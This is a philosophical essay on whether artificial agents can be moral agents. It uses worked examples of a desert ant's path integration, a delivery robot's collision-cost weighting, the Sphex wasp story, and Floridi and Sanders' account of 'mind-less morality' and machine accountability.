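# Can artificial agents be moral agents? The criteria for moral responsibility and why sensing and navigating fall short

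## What makes something a moral agent, and what the dispute is about

Moral agency is the capacity to act rightly or wrongly and to be responsible for doing so. Philosophers have long treated ordinary adults as clear moral agents and argued about young children, people with psychopathy, corporations and some animals. Several decades ago, they began arguing about machines too. In their survey of that debate, *A Normative Approach to Artificial Moral Agency*, the philosophers Behdadi and Munthe (2020) write that it began mostly as a way to try out philosophical theories. The debate became practical once robots and software took on work in transport, healthcare, finance and war, where they can hurt people.

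A man walking through a park might fall and break his wrist because a branch drops on him, a wasp stings him, a delivery robot (a knee-high wheeled machine that carries groceries along footpaths) clips his ankle, a toddler runs into his legs, or an adult who dislikes him shoves him. The injury is the same in each case, but almost everyone would say that the adult did wrong and the branch did not. The other three cases are harder. The wasp attacked him, the robot had sensors that should have detected him, and the toddler will know better in a few years.

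An *agent*, in the minimal sense, is a system that acts on its surroundings in pursuit of a goal and adjusts what it does to what it detects. Everything in the park except the branch meets this definition, at least on a generous reading. A *moral agent* is something that can act for moral reasons and be morally responsible for what it does. A moral reason is a consideration such as "this will hurt him", when it counts for the agent as a reason to stop. Being a moral agent plainly requires more than being an agent in the minimal sense, and the dispute is about how much more and of what kind.

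A *moral patient* is something that others can wrong, or whose interests count morally, whether or not it can itself do wrong. A newborn baby can't do wrong, or even steer its own hands yet, but a parent who lets it go hungry wrongs it, so a moral patient need not be a moral agent. The toddler is just as much a moral patient and is also an agent in the minimal sense, but is at most a beginner as a moral agent. It is less clear whether moral agents must be moral patients. In the Oxford doctoral thesis *On Artificial Moral Agency*, Semler (2025) reports that most writers seem to treat moral agents as a subset of moral patients, finds no obvious reason why they must be, and leaves the matter open. If they need not be, a machine could one day do wrong even though nobody could wrong it.

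### Causing, assessing and blaming

"The robot is responsible for the broken wrist" can mean that the robot caused it. In that sense the branch is responsible too. Semler gives the example of a pedestrian who slips on a patch of ice and hurts their back. The ice caused the injury, and the world would have been better without it, but the ice did nothing wrong. If "moral agent" just meant "thing that brought about a bad outcome", the ice would be one, and she takes this as a good reason to drop the definition. She concedes that a consequentialist who cares only about outcomes might accept the result.

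The same sentence can also be a moral assessment, which judges conduct good or bad by moral standards without necessarily blaming anyone. Semler argues that people make such assessments all the time. When Suzie, a child, punches a classmate, adults call the punch wrong, though few would hold her to account as they would an adult. When someone steals a colleague's dog under threat, the theft is still wrong, even if the threat fully excuses the thief. Semler therefore distinguishes agents whose acts can be wrong from agents who are also accountable for them, and puts children only in the first group.

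She considers the obvious reply that adults call the punch wrong to teach Suzie something, and don't quite mean it. She answers that people say the same about Suzie when Suzie isn't there to hear it, and about adults with severe cognitive impairments whom no lesson will change. This is fairly convincing for a ten-year-old but weaker for a two-year-old, because the evidence is how people talk, and people talk loosely about two-year-olds, as they do about printers.

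Blame is the strongest of the three. Something is *morally responsible* for an act if it is a fitting target of praise or blame for it. The adult who shoved the man is responsible in every sense, because she caused the fall, her conduct was bad, and he can fairly resent it. The robot caused the fall too, but people disagree about whether its conduct can be morally assessed, and whether it can sensibly be blamed is a further question. Much confusion comes from people who argue against blaming machines and think they have also shown that machines can't be morally assessed.

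### Control and knowledge

Aristotle gives the classical account of when blame fits an act in Book III of the *Nicomachean Ethics*. He observes that people praise and blame voluntary acts but pardon or pity involuntary ones. An act is involuntary, he says, when it results from compulsion or ignorance.

Aristotle calls an act compulsory when its source lies outside the person, who contributes nothing, as when a wind carries someone off. Acts done under threat or in an emergency are harder to classify. A captain who throws his cargo overboard in a storm would not do so in ordinary circumstances, but he moves his own limbs and could refrain, so Aristotle counts the act as closer to voluntary. Ignorance excuses an act only when it concerns the particular circumstances, such as mistaking one's son for an enemy or giving someone a medicine without knowing it will kill them. Ignorance of what one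 ought to do is no excuse, and neither is ignorance that one has brought on oneself. Aristotle mentions laws that doubled the penalty for drunk offenders because they could have avoided getting drunk.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018), modern philosophers still usually recognise two conditions for responsibility, control and knowledge (the "epistemic" condition), which are each necessary and together sufficient. Neither has a settled definition. One standard account of control requires that the agent could have done otherwise. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* describes accounts of the knowledge condition that range from requiring awareness that the act is wrong all things considered to requiring only the capacity to notice the features that make it wrong.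 A few philosophers treat knowledge as part of control or deny that it is a separate condition.

Aristotle says that children and animals also act voluntarily. By his definition, the toddler in the park ran into the man voluntarily, because she moved her own legs and could see him in front of her, and the wasp's sting may be voluntary too. He says that children and animals lack *choice*, by which he means a desire for something in one's power that results from deliberation. Control and knowledge are therefore good criteria for judging the acts of someone who is already a candidate for blame, but they don't determine who is a candidate. This gap matters a good deal for machines, and most of the other conditions that philosophers have proposed for moral agency are attempts to fill it.

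*Determinism* is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. If it is true, the shove in the park was settled before the woman was born, and it is hard to say in what sense she could have held back. Compatibilists think she can still be responsible, and incompatibilists disagree. A robot that runs a fixed program raises the same worry more obviously.

A being is *phenomenally conscious* if it has experiences that feel like something from the inside. In 1974, the philosopher Thomas Nagel described this as there being "something it is like to be" that creature. A camera registers red light, but a person who looks at a tomato also experiences red. *Sentience* is the narrower capacity for experiences that feel good or bad, such as pleasure and pain. A being that experienced colours but never enjoyed or minded anything would be conscious but not sentient.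 Many philosophers think that sentience is what makes something a moral patient. Whether a moral agent needs sentience, or consciousness of any kind, is much more controversial.

### Moor's four grades of ethical machine

In 2006, James Moor, a philosopher at Dartmouth College, proposed a scale for machines that people still use. *Taking the Intentional Stance Toward Robot Ethics* (Moor, 2007) explains it again with examples.

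- *Ethical impact agents* are machines whose actions have ethical consequences, whether or not anyone intended them. His example is a computerised watch that gets its owner to appointments on time.
- *Implicit ethical agents* have ethical considerations, usually to do with safety or security, built into their design. A cash machine checks the customer's balance and has to pay out the right amount.
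- *Explicit ethical agents* can pick out what is ethically relevant across a variety of situations and decide what to do, including when principles conflict. Moor had to go to fiction here, to Isaac Asimov's robots, who consult three laws before they act.
- *Full ethical agents* make ethical judgments and also have consciousness, free will and intentionality (the capacity to have thoughts that are about something). The example is a normal adult human.

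Moor uses "agent" loosely enough to include a watch, which pursues no goals. A delivery robot that brakes for pedestrians belongs to his implicit grade. Semler points out that only the full grade matches what philosophers ordinarily mean by a moral agent. Moor advised engineers not to aim for that grade yet.

The boundary between implicit and explicit ethical agents has become the difficult one. In 2007 Moor wrote that an explicit ethical agent will have general principles "or at least act as if it had" them, and he allowed that the difference from an implicit agent may sometimes be a matter of degree. *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, his essay from two years later, drops the "as if" from the corresponding sentence. At that time he thought of explicit ethical robots as science fiction. He proposed testing such a robot by asking it to justify its decisions and seeing whether its justifications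 are as persuasive as those of good human decision-makers. Today's language models write moral justifications on request, often good ones, so whether they count as explicit ethical agents depends heavily on whether acting as if one had principles is enough.

In *how ethical is your ethical robot*, the roboticist Alan Winfield warns against treating the steps on Moor's scale as equal. He writes that the step from impact to implicit agents is small, the step to explicit agents is much bigger, and a "huge gulf" separates those from full ethical agents, which he thinks would almost certainly need something close to human intelligence. He is probably right about the gulf, but intelligence may be the wrong way to measure it. Moor's full ethical agents also have consciousness, intentionality and free will, and nothing in his scale implies that greater intelligence would give a machine these properties.

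### The two camps

Behdadi and Munthe sort most of the debate into two camps. On the *standard view*, a moral agent must have certain inner states and powers, namely rationality, free will or autonomy, and phenomenal consciousness. On the *functionalist view*, moral agency depends only on what a system does and how it is organised, so the behaviour and responses that the standard view treats as mere signs of moral agency are enough for it. "Functionalist" here refers only to a view of moral agency, so someone can hold a functionalist theory of the mind in general without belonging to this camp.

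They take the standard view from the philosopher Deborah Johnson, who in 2006 set out what it takes to act rather than merely behave. The agent must cause a physical event with its body, and the event must have some morally important effect. The agent must also have an internal state, made up of its own desires, beliefs and the like, that amounts to a reason for acting and directly causes the event. The adult in the park meets all these conditions. The robot's body hit the man's ankle and the effect mattered morally, but on Johnson's account no desire or belief of the robot's own caused the collision, so the robot behaved but did not act. Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders state the functionalist view most clearly, and their criteria do not mention a mind.

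The two camps could agree on everything a robot does and still disagree about whether it is a moral agent. Functionalists argue that nobody inspects other people's minds directly either, and that people attribute beliefs and intentions to one another from behaviour. Linda Johansson (2010) takes a position in between. She keeps something like the standard definition but says that in practice anything showing the usual signs of inner states should be treated *as if* it had them. Behdadi and Munthe think this greatly weakens the functionalist case, because if treating a machine "as if" it had inner states meets every practical need, nobody needs to redefine moral agency.

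They also doubt that the camps disagree as much as they seem to. Beliefs, desires and rational choice can all be understood as dispositions, or tendencies to respond in certain ways to certain inputs. In that sense, even a stock-trading program or the Go-playing system AlphaGo might count as rational within its own small domain. The dispute over rationality then mostly disappears, leaving disagreements about consciousness, free will, and whether something that people designed can be the real source of what it does.

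Part of the dispute is about what "moral agent" means. Semler counts eight meanings in the literature, including something that has obligations, something that is open to praise and blame, and something that acts competently in moral matters. Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, who build ethical decision software, grant that responsibility requires intentionality and, in some sense, free will. They claim only that a machine could do the right thing and justify it by a sound principle. Johnson could accept most of that and still deny that the machine is a moral agent. Behdadi and Munthe suspect that much of the literature consists of disagreement of this kind, and would rather ask how far to include machines in practices such as blaming.

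The dispute is about more than definitions, as Semler's position shows. She argues, against the standard camp, that moral agency does not require consciousness, and that AI systems could qualify in principle. But she also argues that the systems of January 2025 did not qualify, because they lacked mental states and had only minimal moral competence. Someone could accept all her definitions and still disagree with her about whether those systems qualified.

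### Seven test cases

Any proposed condition for moral agency must give plausible results for more than adults and robots. Seven cases cover most of the relevant range.

- **A thermostat** turns the heating on when the room gets colder than its setting. It detects something and adjusts, so anyone who thinks that this is enough for moral agency has to explain what a thermostat could do wrong.
- **A desert ant** leaves its nest, finds food and gets home again across open ground. It is far more capable than the thermostat, and nobody blames it for anything.
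- **A delivery robot** moves among people and can injure them, on errands that a company has set.
- **A toddler** feels pain, wants things and is starting to learn rules. Since toddlers are conscious and sentient, they show that consciousness and sentience are not enough for full responsibility.
- **A normal adult** is the case that a theory has to get right, unless its author is willing to say that nobody is ever responsible.
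- **A corporation** has no feelings and no body of its own, yet people blame corporations and courts fine them. Semler allows that groups might be fully responsible, provided that they are genuine agents with the right capacities.
- **An AI agent that runs on a language model** is a program trained on huge amounts of text and connected to tools, so that it can send emails, run code or buy things on someone's behalf. It can explain why shoving a stranger is wrong far better than the toddler can, though the toddler is the one who can feel a shove.

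## Sensing, navigating and pursuing a goal

A thermostat, a desert ant and a delivery robot all detect something and adjust what they do in pursuit of a goal, so all three are agents in the minimal sense. Most definitions of AI agents are about as loose. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, write that prevailing definitions rely mainly on autonomy and goal-directedness. Some researchers have tried to define agency more strictly, but they disagree about whether a robot belongs with the ant or the thermostat.

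### Stricter definitions of an agent

In *Defining Agency* (2009), the cognitive scientists Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde set out three conditions that something must meet to be an agent.

*Individuality* means that the system itself marks where it ends and its surroundings begin. A bacterium does this by constantly rebuilding its own membrane. A thermostat doesn't, so people can choose whether to count the boiler as part of the system.

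*Interactional asymmetry* means that the system is the source of what it does. Energy use and movement alone don't show whether it is. A gliding bird uses the wind's energy and very little of its own, yet it is clearly doing something. Someone who dives off a cliff moves through the air in almost the same way as someone who falls off it, but only the diver acts. Barandiaran and colleagues propose that an agent changes the terms on which it and its surroundings affect each other. They write S for the agent's state and E for the environment's state. Changes in each depend on both, so this part of the model is symmetrical. They then add an equation, Δp = H(S), which holds only for some stretch of time. Here the agent's own state changes p, one of the conditions that govern the whole interaction. When the diver pushes off, her own muscles take her from standing on solid ground to falling freely.

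*Normativity* means that the activity can succeed or fail by a standard that comes from the system itself. A Parkinson's tremor comes from the person's own body, but it isn't an action because it isn't aimed at anything. A kitten isn't acting when its mother warms it, either. The warmth is good for the kitten by the kitten's own standard, but the mother provides it.

Under the full definition, an agent is a network of processes that keep one another going and would run down if separated, and it regulates its interactions with its surroundings in ways that help sustain the network. The ant qualifies, since an ant that stops finding food dies. The thermostat fails, because it gains nothing from a warm room and somebody else chose the temperature. The delivery robot fails too, since someone could switch it off for a year and find it much as it was. It also only optimises a function fixed from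 outside, and Barandiaran and colleagues say researchers should not treat such a system as a model of agency. They don't limit agency to living things, though, and they think robots might one day qualify by sustaining something other than a metabolism, such as a set of habits.

The computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton attribute agency more readily than Barandiaran and colleagues do. Their *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025) treats agency as a profile of seven capacities that come in degrees: representing the environment, having goals, assigning expected values to possible behaviours, deciding, planning, learning and working without outside control. A motion-sensitive light switch has hardly any of these capacities. A robot vacuum cleaner that learns a map of the room and starts up when the floor gets dusty has some, as does a sponge larva that swims towards light,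 and Chai and Railton see little reason to deny either one some claim to being an agent. They look at what a system can do, whereas Barandiaran and colleagues look at whether anything is at stake for it.

The philosopher Patrick Butlin looks at how the system came to behave as it does. He starts from Fred Dretske's theory, on which behaviour counts as action if the system learned to produce it in response to an internal state, partly because that state tracks something outside the system. A bird that learns to peck at red pellets meets this condition. So does AlexNet, a 2012 program that learned to label photographs. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, Butlin (2022) thinks the theory is too broad because it counts AlexNet's labelling as action, even though AlexNet received the correct label after each photograph in training and its answers had no effect on which photograph came next.

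In *reinforcement learning*, a system acts, receives a score instead of a correct answer, and then faces a situation that its own action helped to bring about. To do well, it must learn to do things now that pay off later. One method, Q-learning, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total reward that will follow from taking action a in situation s. After each action the system shifts the estimate in the direction of this error:

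R + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward the agent just received, Q(s′, a′) is its estimate for the best action in the new situation, and γ is a discount on later rewards. Suppose a robot earns 10 points for crossing a road at a signal and nothing for rolling up to the signal. All its estimates start at 0, γ is 0.9, and for simplicity it corrects each estimate by the whole error. On the first trip, it learns that crossing at the signal is worth 10. On the second trip, the error for rolling up to the signal is 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9, so its estimate for that step rises to 9, even though the step itself earns no points.

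Butlin's test is whether an agent produces its outputs as a result of learning from what its outputs lead to. A robot programmed to get through one particular maze fails, and so does a planner that works from a model its programmer supplied. The heart also fails, although it has a function and can perform it badly. Language models that have only learned to predict the next word fail because, during that training, their outputs never affect their later inputs. Developers now commonly train language models with reinforcement learning as well, so an AI agent that runs on one is a much better candidate than the models Butlin ruled out.

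Nobody has settled which of these accounts is right, but the answer may not matter much for moral agency, since the ant meets even the strictest account and nobody thinks ants are moral agents.

### How a desert ant gets home

Desert ants of the genus *Cataglyphis* search for food across open ground and then have to find their way back to a nest entrance that is often just a tiny hole. They do this largely by *path integration*. The desert ant study *A simple mathematical model using centred loops and random perturbations* describes this as continuously measuring and adding up every movement. The result is a running total of the distance and direction back to the start, called the *home vector*. According to *Vector-based navigation in desert ants*, the ants get direction from the sky, the Earth's magnetic field and the wind, and distance from the way the ground streams past them and from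 counting their steps.

Suppose an ant walks 30 m east from its nest and then 40 m north, where it finds a dead beetle. The nest is now 30 m west and 40 m south of the ant. The ant runs straight home, a distance of √(30² + 40²) = 50 m in a direction about 37 degrees west of due south.

Now suppose somebody picks up the ant at the beetle and puts it down 20 m further east. The nest is now 64 m away, in a more westerly direction. But the ant's running total covers only its own steps, so it doesn't include this move. The ant runs the same 50 m in the same direction as before and stops 20 m east of the nest.

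Real ants make this mistake. *Ants' navigation in an unfamiliar environment is influenced by their experience* reports that when Wehner and Srinivasan tested two species, *Cataglyphis albicans* and *Cataglyphis bicolor*, the ants centred their search for the nest on the spot where the home-vector run ended. Biologists have to work quite hard to isolate the effect. *Context-dependent influence of path integration on nest plume following in desert ants* describes experiments on *Cataglyphis fortis* in 2024 and 2025 on a flat Tunisian salt pan. The researchers flattened the mound over the nest and gave the ants a day to get used to the change. They put a feeder 12 m away, at right angles to the wind, so that the smell of the nest would not blow straight to it.

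A good control is to catch some ants at the feeder and others just before they enter the nest, then release both groups in the same unfamiliar place. The second group's home vector is already almost zero, so any difference between the groups should come from the vector and not from the surroundings. *The balbyter ant Camponotus fulvopilosus combines several navigational strategies to support homing* uses this design on a different genus of ant.

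In *A dung beetle that path integrates without the use of landmarks*, researchers moved dung beetles 50 cm as they collected food. The beetles set off parallel to their original way home, and the centre of their search shifted by 0.94 cm for each centimetre they had been moved sideways and by 0.87 cm for each centimetre towards or away from the burrow.

Ants navigate more flexibly than they would by vector arithmetic alone. Their errors grow with the length of the trip, and they use landmarks where there are any. Some ants don't follow the vector to the end. In the study that cites Wehner and Srinivasan, the ants stayed around their release point and didn't drift towards where their remaining vector pointed, and the study offers only hypotheses about why.

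The ant therefore has much of what people mean by agency. It has a goal, tracks its position relative to that goal, and can fail by its own standard. Whether it also feels anything is a separate question. But its home vector contains only a distance and a direction, with no information about anyone else. If the ant's way home crosses a picnicker's leg, it treats the leg as terrain. Better navigation would bring the ant home more reliably without bringing it any closer to caring about the person.

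### How a delivery robot avoids people

A delivery robot at least has people in its model of the world. Typically many times a second, it senses its surroundings with cameras and other sensors, locates itself, plans a route and moves a little way along it. It locates itself partly by counting wheel turns, much as the ant counts steps, and corrects the accumulated error against a map.

The planning step is where people come in. Suppose that the robot gives each route a cost and takes the cheapest:

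cost = time + w × collision risk

Time is in seconds, collision risk is the probability of hitting someone on the trip, and w is a weight an engineer chose. Route A goes through a busy square, and route B goes around it.

| Route | Time | Collision risk | Cost if w = 1000 | Cost if w = 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 s | 0.02 | 80 | 70 |
| B | 75 s | 0.001 | 76 | 75.5 |

With w at 1000 the robot goes round the square, and with w at 500 it goes through it. The two routes have the same cost when w is about 789. Since the cost is in seconds, w is the delay that counts as being as bad as one certain collision, which is nearly 17 minutes at 1000 and a little over eight at 500. Over a thousand trips, the lower setting would save about four hours of driving and cause about 19 more collisions.

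The robot went round the square because that route scored 76 and the route through it scored 80, though a bystander might well call the robot considerate. If an engineer relabelled the risk column "puddles" and left the figures alone, the robot would take the same routes. If she set w to zero, it would go through the square every time, and if she made w negative, it would favour routes where it was more likely to hit someone. It would follow either setting just as reliably, and it would have no basis for rejecting the change.

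The engineer had a moral reason to include the number w, because she knows that people break their wrists. Her reason explains why the robot behaves cautiously, but the robot doesn't have that reason. It has only the number, just as a thermostat has only a setting of 20 degrees and not its owner's liking for that temperature. Nothing in the robot treats a person's injury as a reason to go another way.

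*Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (Butlin, 2023) seems to point the other way. It argues that learning systems which search ahead with a model of their environment are capable of something that may reasonably be called action for reasons. The delivery robot also looks ahead and compares outcomes. If it had learned its model of the streets from its own trips, we could fairly say that it took route B because route B was less likely to end in a collision. This is a reason in a thin sense, because a predicted outcome made the difference to what the robot did. For it to be a moral reason, the outcome would have to count because of its effect on the person, but in the robot it counts because of w.

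### Whether human caution is also a weighting

The obvious objection is that people do the same thing. A driver who speeds to save a minute accepts slightly more risk to others. Transport ministries assign a monetary value to each death that a safer road would prevent. The similarity may go deeper, since Butlin reports that most psychologists and neuroscientists who study agency think that people, like other animals, learn by reinforcement. If so, something in the driver's brain plays the part of w, and she slows down near a school because one quantity is larger than another. It would then be unfair to dismiss the robot because it only follows a number.

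I think the objection is right about the number. But if arithmetic can't be moral, then human beings can't be moral either, if their brains turn out to do arithmetic. The difference has to lie in what can change the number.

Suppose the driver hears that the man on the crossing has just had an operation and can't move quickly. She gives him more time without anyone changing a penalty, even if she has never met such a case. The delivery robot has no way to represent this information. An engineer could add a term for people recovering from surgery, but someone would have to do the same for each new consideration.

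A robot that learned its own weight would do better, but only up to a point. If it lost points for every complaint, it would become more careful as complaints came in. If people then gave up complaining, it would become careless again, no matter how many of them it was still hitting. Drivers also slow down for speed cameras and speed up after them, but a driver can see that the danger to pedestrians is the same with or without the camera, and can be ashamed of having acted as if it weren't.

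This suggests testing a system by giving it a morally relevant fact that its designers didn't plan for, leaving its rewards and penalties alone, and seeing whether its conduct changes in the right direction. Normal adults often pass, toddlers sometimes do, and the delivery robot never does. An AI agent that runs on a language model may well pass, at least on the surface, but how much that shows depends on what responding to a moral reason involves. So the route example counts against robots of this design but doesn't settle whether other machines can be moral agents. Even if the driver's responsiveness is only a larger set of weights, as a defender of the weighting view can say, that larger set would be what makes her a candidate for moral agency, and the robot lacks it.

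### The wasp that supposedly never learned

A simpler explanation of why insects and robots fall short is that they are rigid. For decades the standard evidence was a story about *Sphex*, a digger wasp. The wasp paralyses a cricket, drags it to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes in to inspect, then comes out and pulls the cricket inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches during the inspection, she drags it back to the entrance and inspects again. One experimenter did this forty times, and the wasp never pulled the cricket straight in. The repetition made her apparent forethought look like a fixed routine.

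The engineer Dean Wooldridge told the story in a 1963 book about the brain. Douglas Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for this kind of mindless routine. The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the story for thirty years, partly to express the fear that humans might be sphexish too and only seem to be free.

Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote back to its source and found that the evidence had always been mixed. The French naturalist Henri Fabre reported the forty repetitions in 1879, but he also described a second colony that behaved differently. After two or three attempts, one wasp there seized the cricket by its antennae and dragged it straight in, and her neighbours eventually did the same. The next day, at another site, he found wasps that he could fool every time. Wooldridge's likely source, a popular biology book from 1931, gives the forty repetitions and then,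 in the same paragraph, reports that the Peckhams had tried the test on an American *Sphex*, which stopped repeating itself after a number of trials. Wooldridge left out that result and Fabre's name, which made the story hard to check.

Keijzer concludes that digger wasps very often don't repeat themselves endlessly, and that there are sometimes practical reasons for going back to inspect. He suggests the story of their endless repetition has lasted because it is useful both to people who think human minds are deeply different from insect minds and to people who think they aren't, and because it appeals to people's automatic habit of sorting things into agents and non-agents.

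The story is therefore poor evidence that insects are automata, and even good evidence wouldn't help much with the question of responsibility. Fabre's second colony adjusted to the trick and his first did not, but nobody would hold a wasp from the second colony more responsible for a sting. Flexibility only made those wasps better at getting crickets into burrows. Finding cleverer ways through the square would make a robot a better courier, but it would not change the robot's regard for the people there.

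### What would have to be added

Suppose the robot breaks a man's wrist. He can complain to the company that runs it. For a complaint against the robot itself to make sense, the robot would need more than the ability to sense, navigate and pursue a goal, and philosophers disagree about how much more.

The route example directly supports adding the requirement that the robot be able to treat the man's injury as a reason, including kinds of injury that nobody had listed for it. Chai and Railton include a similar capacity, self-regulation in the light of norms, among those that more sophisticated agents have in addition to the seven basic ones.

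An artificial agent might also need some kind of freedom to be a moral agent, since a program that fixes every turn seems to leave it no chance to hold back. Potter and Mitchell (2022), in *Naturalising Agent Causation*, give eight criteria, all matters of degree, for whether an organism as a whole causes what it does. They think an organism could meet these criteria and still lack free will, because free will also includes the ability to reason about one's own reasons.

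Someone else gave the robot its goal, and Chai and Railton note that people still set most of the goals that AI systems pursue. If responsibility requires goals of one's own, the robot would need those too. Many philosophers would also require consciousness, because they think a thing with no experiences can't understand what a broken wrist is like.

Finally, for an artificial agent to be morally responsible, blaming it would have to be fitting. Chandra Sripada, a philosopher and psychiatrist, asks in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility* whether an agent with a reinforcement learning architecture can be genuinely morally responsible. Granting that such a system is an agent does not answer this question.

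Other philosophers think this list is far too long, at least if the aim is only to judge the robot's conduct good or bad. They hold that using information to choose between route A and route B is enough to make a system's choice open to moral assessment.

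## The view that any decision-making system can be morally assessed

The best-known argument for a much shorter list of criteria comes from the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist Jeff Sanders. In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), they argue that something can be a moral agent without free will, mental states or responsibility, and they call this "mind-less morality". Floridi repeats the argument with worked examples in *The Ethics of Information* (2013). In an earlier paper, *Artificial Evil*, Floridi and Sanders argued that some harms involving software don't fit neatly into either of the traditional categories of moral evil, such as torture, and natural evil, such as earthquakes.

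They use "moral agent" for anything whose actions can cause good or evil, which drops the responsibility the term usually implies. Their position is easier to accept if it is only a claim about moral assessment.

### Levels of abstraction

Floridi thinks people keep disagreeing about what an agent is because they don't say which features of a system they are looking at. He calls a choice of features to observe a *level of abstraction*. A thermostat doesn't appear to interact with anything if someone records only its colour, but it does if they also record the room temperature and the signal to the heater. Alan Turing made a choice of this kind in 1950, when he replaced the question of whether machines can think with a test in which the judge sees only a typed conversation.

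At the crudest level, Floridi says, an agent is any system that produces an effect on its surroundings. An earthquake does that, so he adds three criteria:

- *Interactivity*: the system and its surroundings can act on each other.
- *Autonomy*: the system can change its own state without directly responding to something outside it.
- *Adaptability*: the system's interactions can change the rules by which it changes state.

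He imagines what a video camera would record in 30 seconds. A pendulum is autonomous but neither interactive nor adaptable. A postbox is only interactive. A juggernaut, a huge vehicle that crushes whatever is in its way, is interactive and autonomous but not adaptable, because nothing it meets changes how it moves. An ordinary person meets all three criteria.

Adaptability depends most on the observer, as Floridi shows with a machine that Donald Michie described in 1961. It plays noughts and crosses and consists of 304 matchboxes, one for each position in which it might have to move. Each box contains coloured beads that stand for the possible moves, and the operator chooses a move by drawing a bead at random from the box for the current position. If the machine loses, he removes a bead for each move it made. After a draw he doubles the beads for those moves, and after a win he quadruples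 them. After enough games, the machine never loses. For example, if a box starts with one bead for each of four moves and the machine wins with one of them, the chance of repeating that move rises from 1 in 4 to 4 in 7.

Someone who watches a whole tournament sees the machine improve, which they couldn't tell from a single game. At that level it is adaptable and counts as an agent. But someone who opens the boxes sees that the operator always follows the same rules and only the number of beads changes. At that level the beads are part of the machine's state, so it isn't adaptable and isn't an agent.

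Floridi accepts this result. He says that people choose a level of abstraction for a purpose and have to justify that purpose. He thinks the outside view is appropriate for software whose code the users can't read.

### Four systems and three criteria

The table assumes an observer who can watch what each system does but can't look inside it. The thermostat verdicts are Floridi's, and the other rows apply his criteria in the same way.

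| System | Interactive? | Autonomous? | Adaptable? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Yes | No, it only responds to the temperature | Unclear: Floridi says yes for an ordinary one and no for a hospital one | No |
| Desert ant | Yes | Yes, it sets off to look for food unprompted | Yes, it learns landmarks | Yes |
| Delivery robot | Yes | Yes, it plans its own route | Only if it learns from its trips | Depends on the design |
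| Language-model agent | Yes | Yes, it works through many steps after one instruction | Yes, if it keeps notes on its mistakes | Yes, if it keeps notes |

A robot does not meet the adaptability criterion if its engineer fixed the penalty for collisions, because its rule for choosing routes would stay the same after a thousand trips. It would meet the criterion if it adjusted the penalty whenever people complained.

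Whether a language-model agent learns depends on how we describe it, as with the matchbox machine. Developers usually stop adjusting a model before people start using it, so in one sense it doesn't learn during use. But an agent that reads a note about yesterday's mistake may act differently today, and a user would say that it has learned. An engineer could reply that the model hasn't changed and the notes are only part of its state, like the beads.

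Floridi's definition also requires a moral agent to be capable of actions that can cause moral good or evil. He imagines two agents, H and W, looking after patients in a hospital. Both monitor the patients, make decisions based on new information and revise their procedures when a treatment fails. H kills a patient and W cures her. One is human and the other is a program, but an observer at this level can't tell which is which. Floridi concludes that if a human in this position is a moral agent, the program is too.

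By this definition, the ant is also a moral agent if it can do harm, such as biting a sleeping baby. Floridi and Sanders accept that animals can be moral agents in their sense.

Almost any agent would pass this last step because Floridi defines evil so broadly, as an increase in "metaphysical entropy", which is roughly the destruction or impoverishment of anything that exists. He thinks it would be silly to call smashing a stone a crime, but he also thinks a world where a stone and a data file survived would be very slightly better than an otherwise identical world where they didn't. A program that deletes a file nobody wants would therefore do a tiny amount of evil. Readers who don't accept this can keep his three criteria and replace entropy with ordinary harm and benefit.

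### Where good conduct ends

Floridi and Sanders separate good conduct from bad with a *threshold function*, which turns observations of an agent into a value, often a number. People agree in advance on a limit for that value, called the *tolerance*, and an agent that stays within it is good. For a thermostat that monitors hospital patients, the number could be the gap between the patients' actual and desired well-being. For an email filter, it could be the percentage of messages it sorts incorrectly.

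For the delivery robot, the measure could be the risk of a collision on each trip, which was 0.02 through the square and 0.001 around it. If the tolerance is 0.005, a robot that goes around is good and one that goes through is bad. If the tolerance is 0.03, both are good.

Floridi says that people choose the tolerance using ethical judgement, so the function doesn't determine what is right. He also doubts that anyone could express everything relevant about human conduct in numbers. The function is useful because it makes the judgement explicit. People can check whether a robot stays within the tolerance, and they can argue that the tolerance is too high.

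The 2004 version is also very strict, since a single act over the limit makes an agent evil. Nearly every adult would be evil by that standard. Floridi's treatment of the email filter is more sensible because he judges it by its error rate rather than by each message.

### Accountable but not responsible

Floridi agrees that it would be ridiculous to praise or blame a phone app. But he thinks it doesn't follow that the app can't be a moral agent, because that inference confuses accountability with responsibility. In his sense, an agent is *accountable* for an act if it is the source of the act and the act can cause good or evil. It is *responsible* only if it also had the right intentional states, such as knowing what it was doing and meaning to do it. Semler uses "accountable" for something close to what Floridi calls "responsible".

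A search-and-rescue dog that finds a missing person is the source of something good, but for the dog the search is a game. Oedipus killed his father and married his mother after doing all he could to avoid it. Floridi holds that Oedipus is accountable, because he is the source of the evil, but not responsible.

He compares engineers to the parents of an adult murderer. People may blame the parents bitterly, but the parents won't go to prison. Similarly, engineers are responsible for how they design a machine even if they aren't accountable for what it does. This seems to conflict with his claim that nobody can be responsible without being accountable. He could answer that the parents are accountable and responsible for how they raised their son, but not for the murders. The engineers would then still be accountable for the design.

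Floridi wants to be able to hold machines accountable because it is often hard to find the person responsible. Teams write software, reuse components of uncertain origin and hand the result to others to maintain, and the program may then change as it learns.

He proposes three sanctions for a machine that behaves badly, modelled on how societies treat human wrongdoers. People can monitor and modify the machine, disconnect it from other systems, or delete it without a backup. Antivirus programs already treat infected files similarly. He also asks whether to sanction only the copy that misbehaved or every copy. If all the copies would behave the same way, he says, a reason to delete one is a reason to delete them all. This reasoning would often apply to agents that run on the same language model, although different notes and instructions can make them behave differently.

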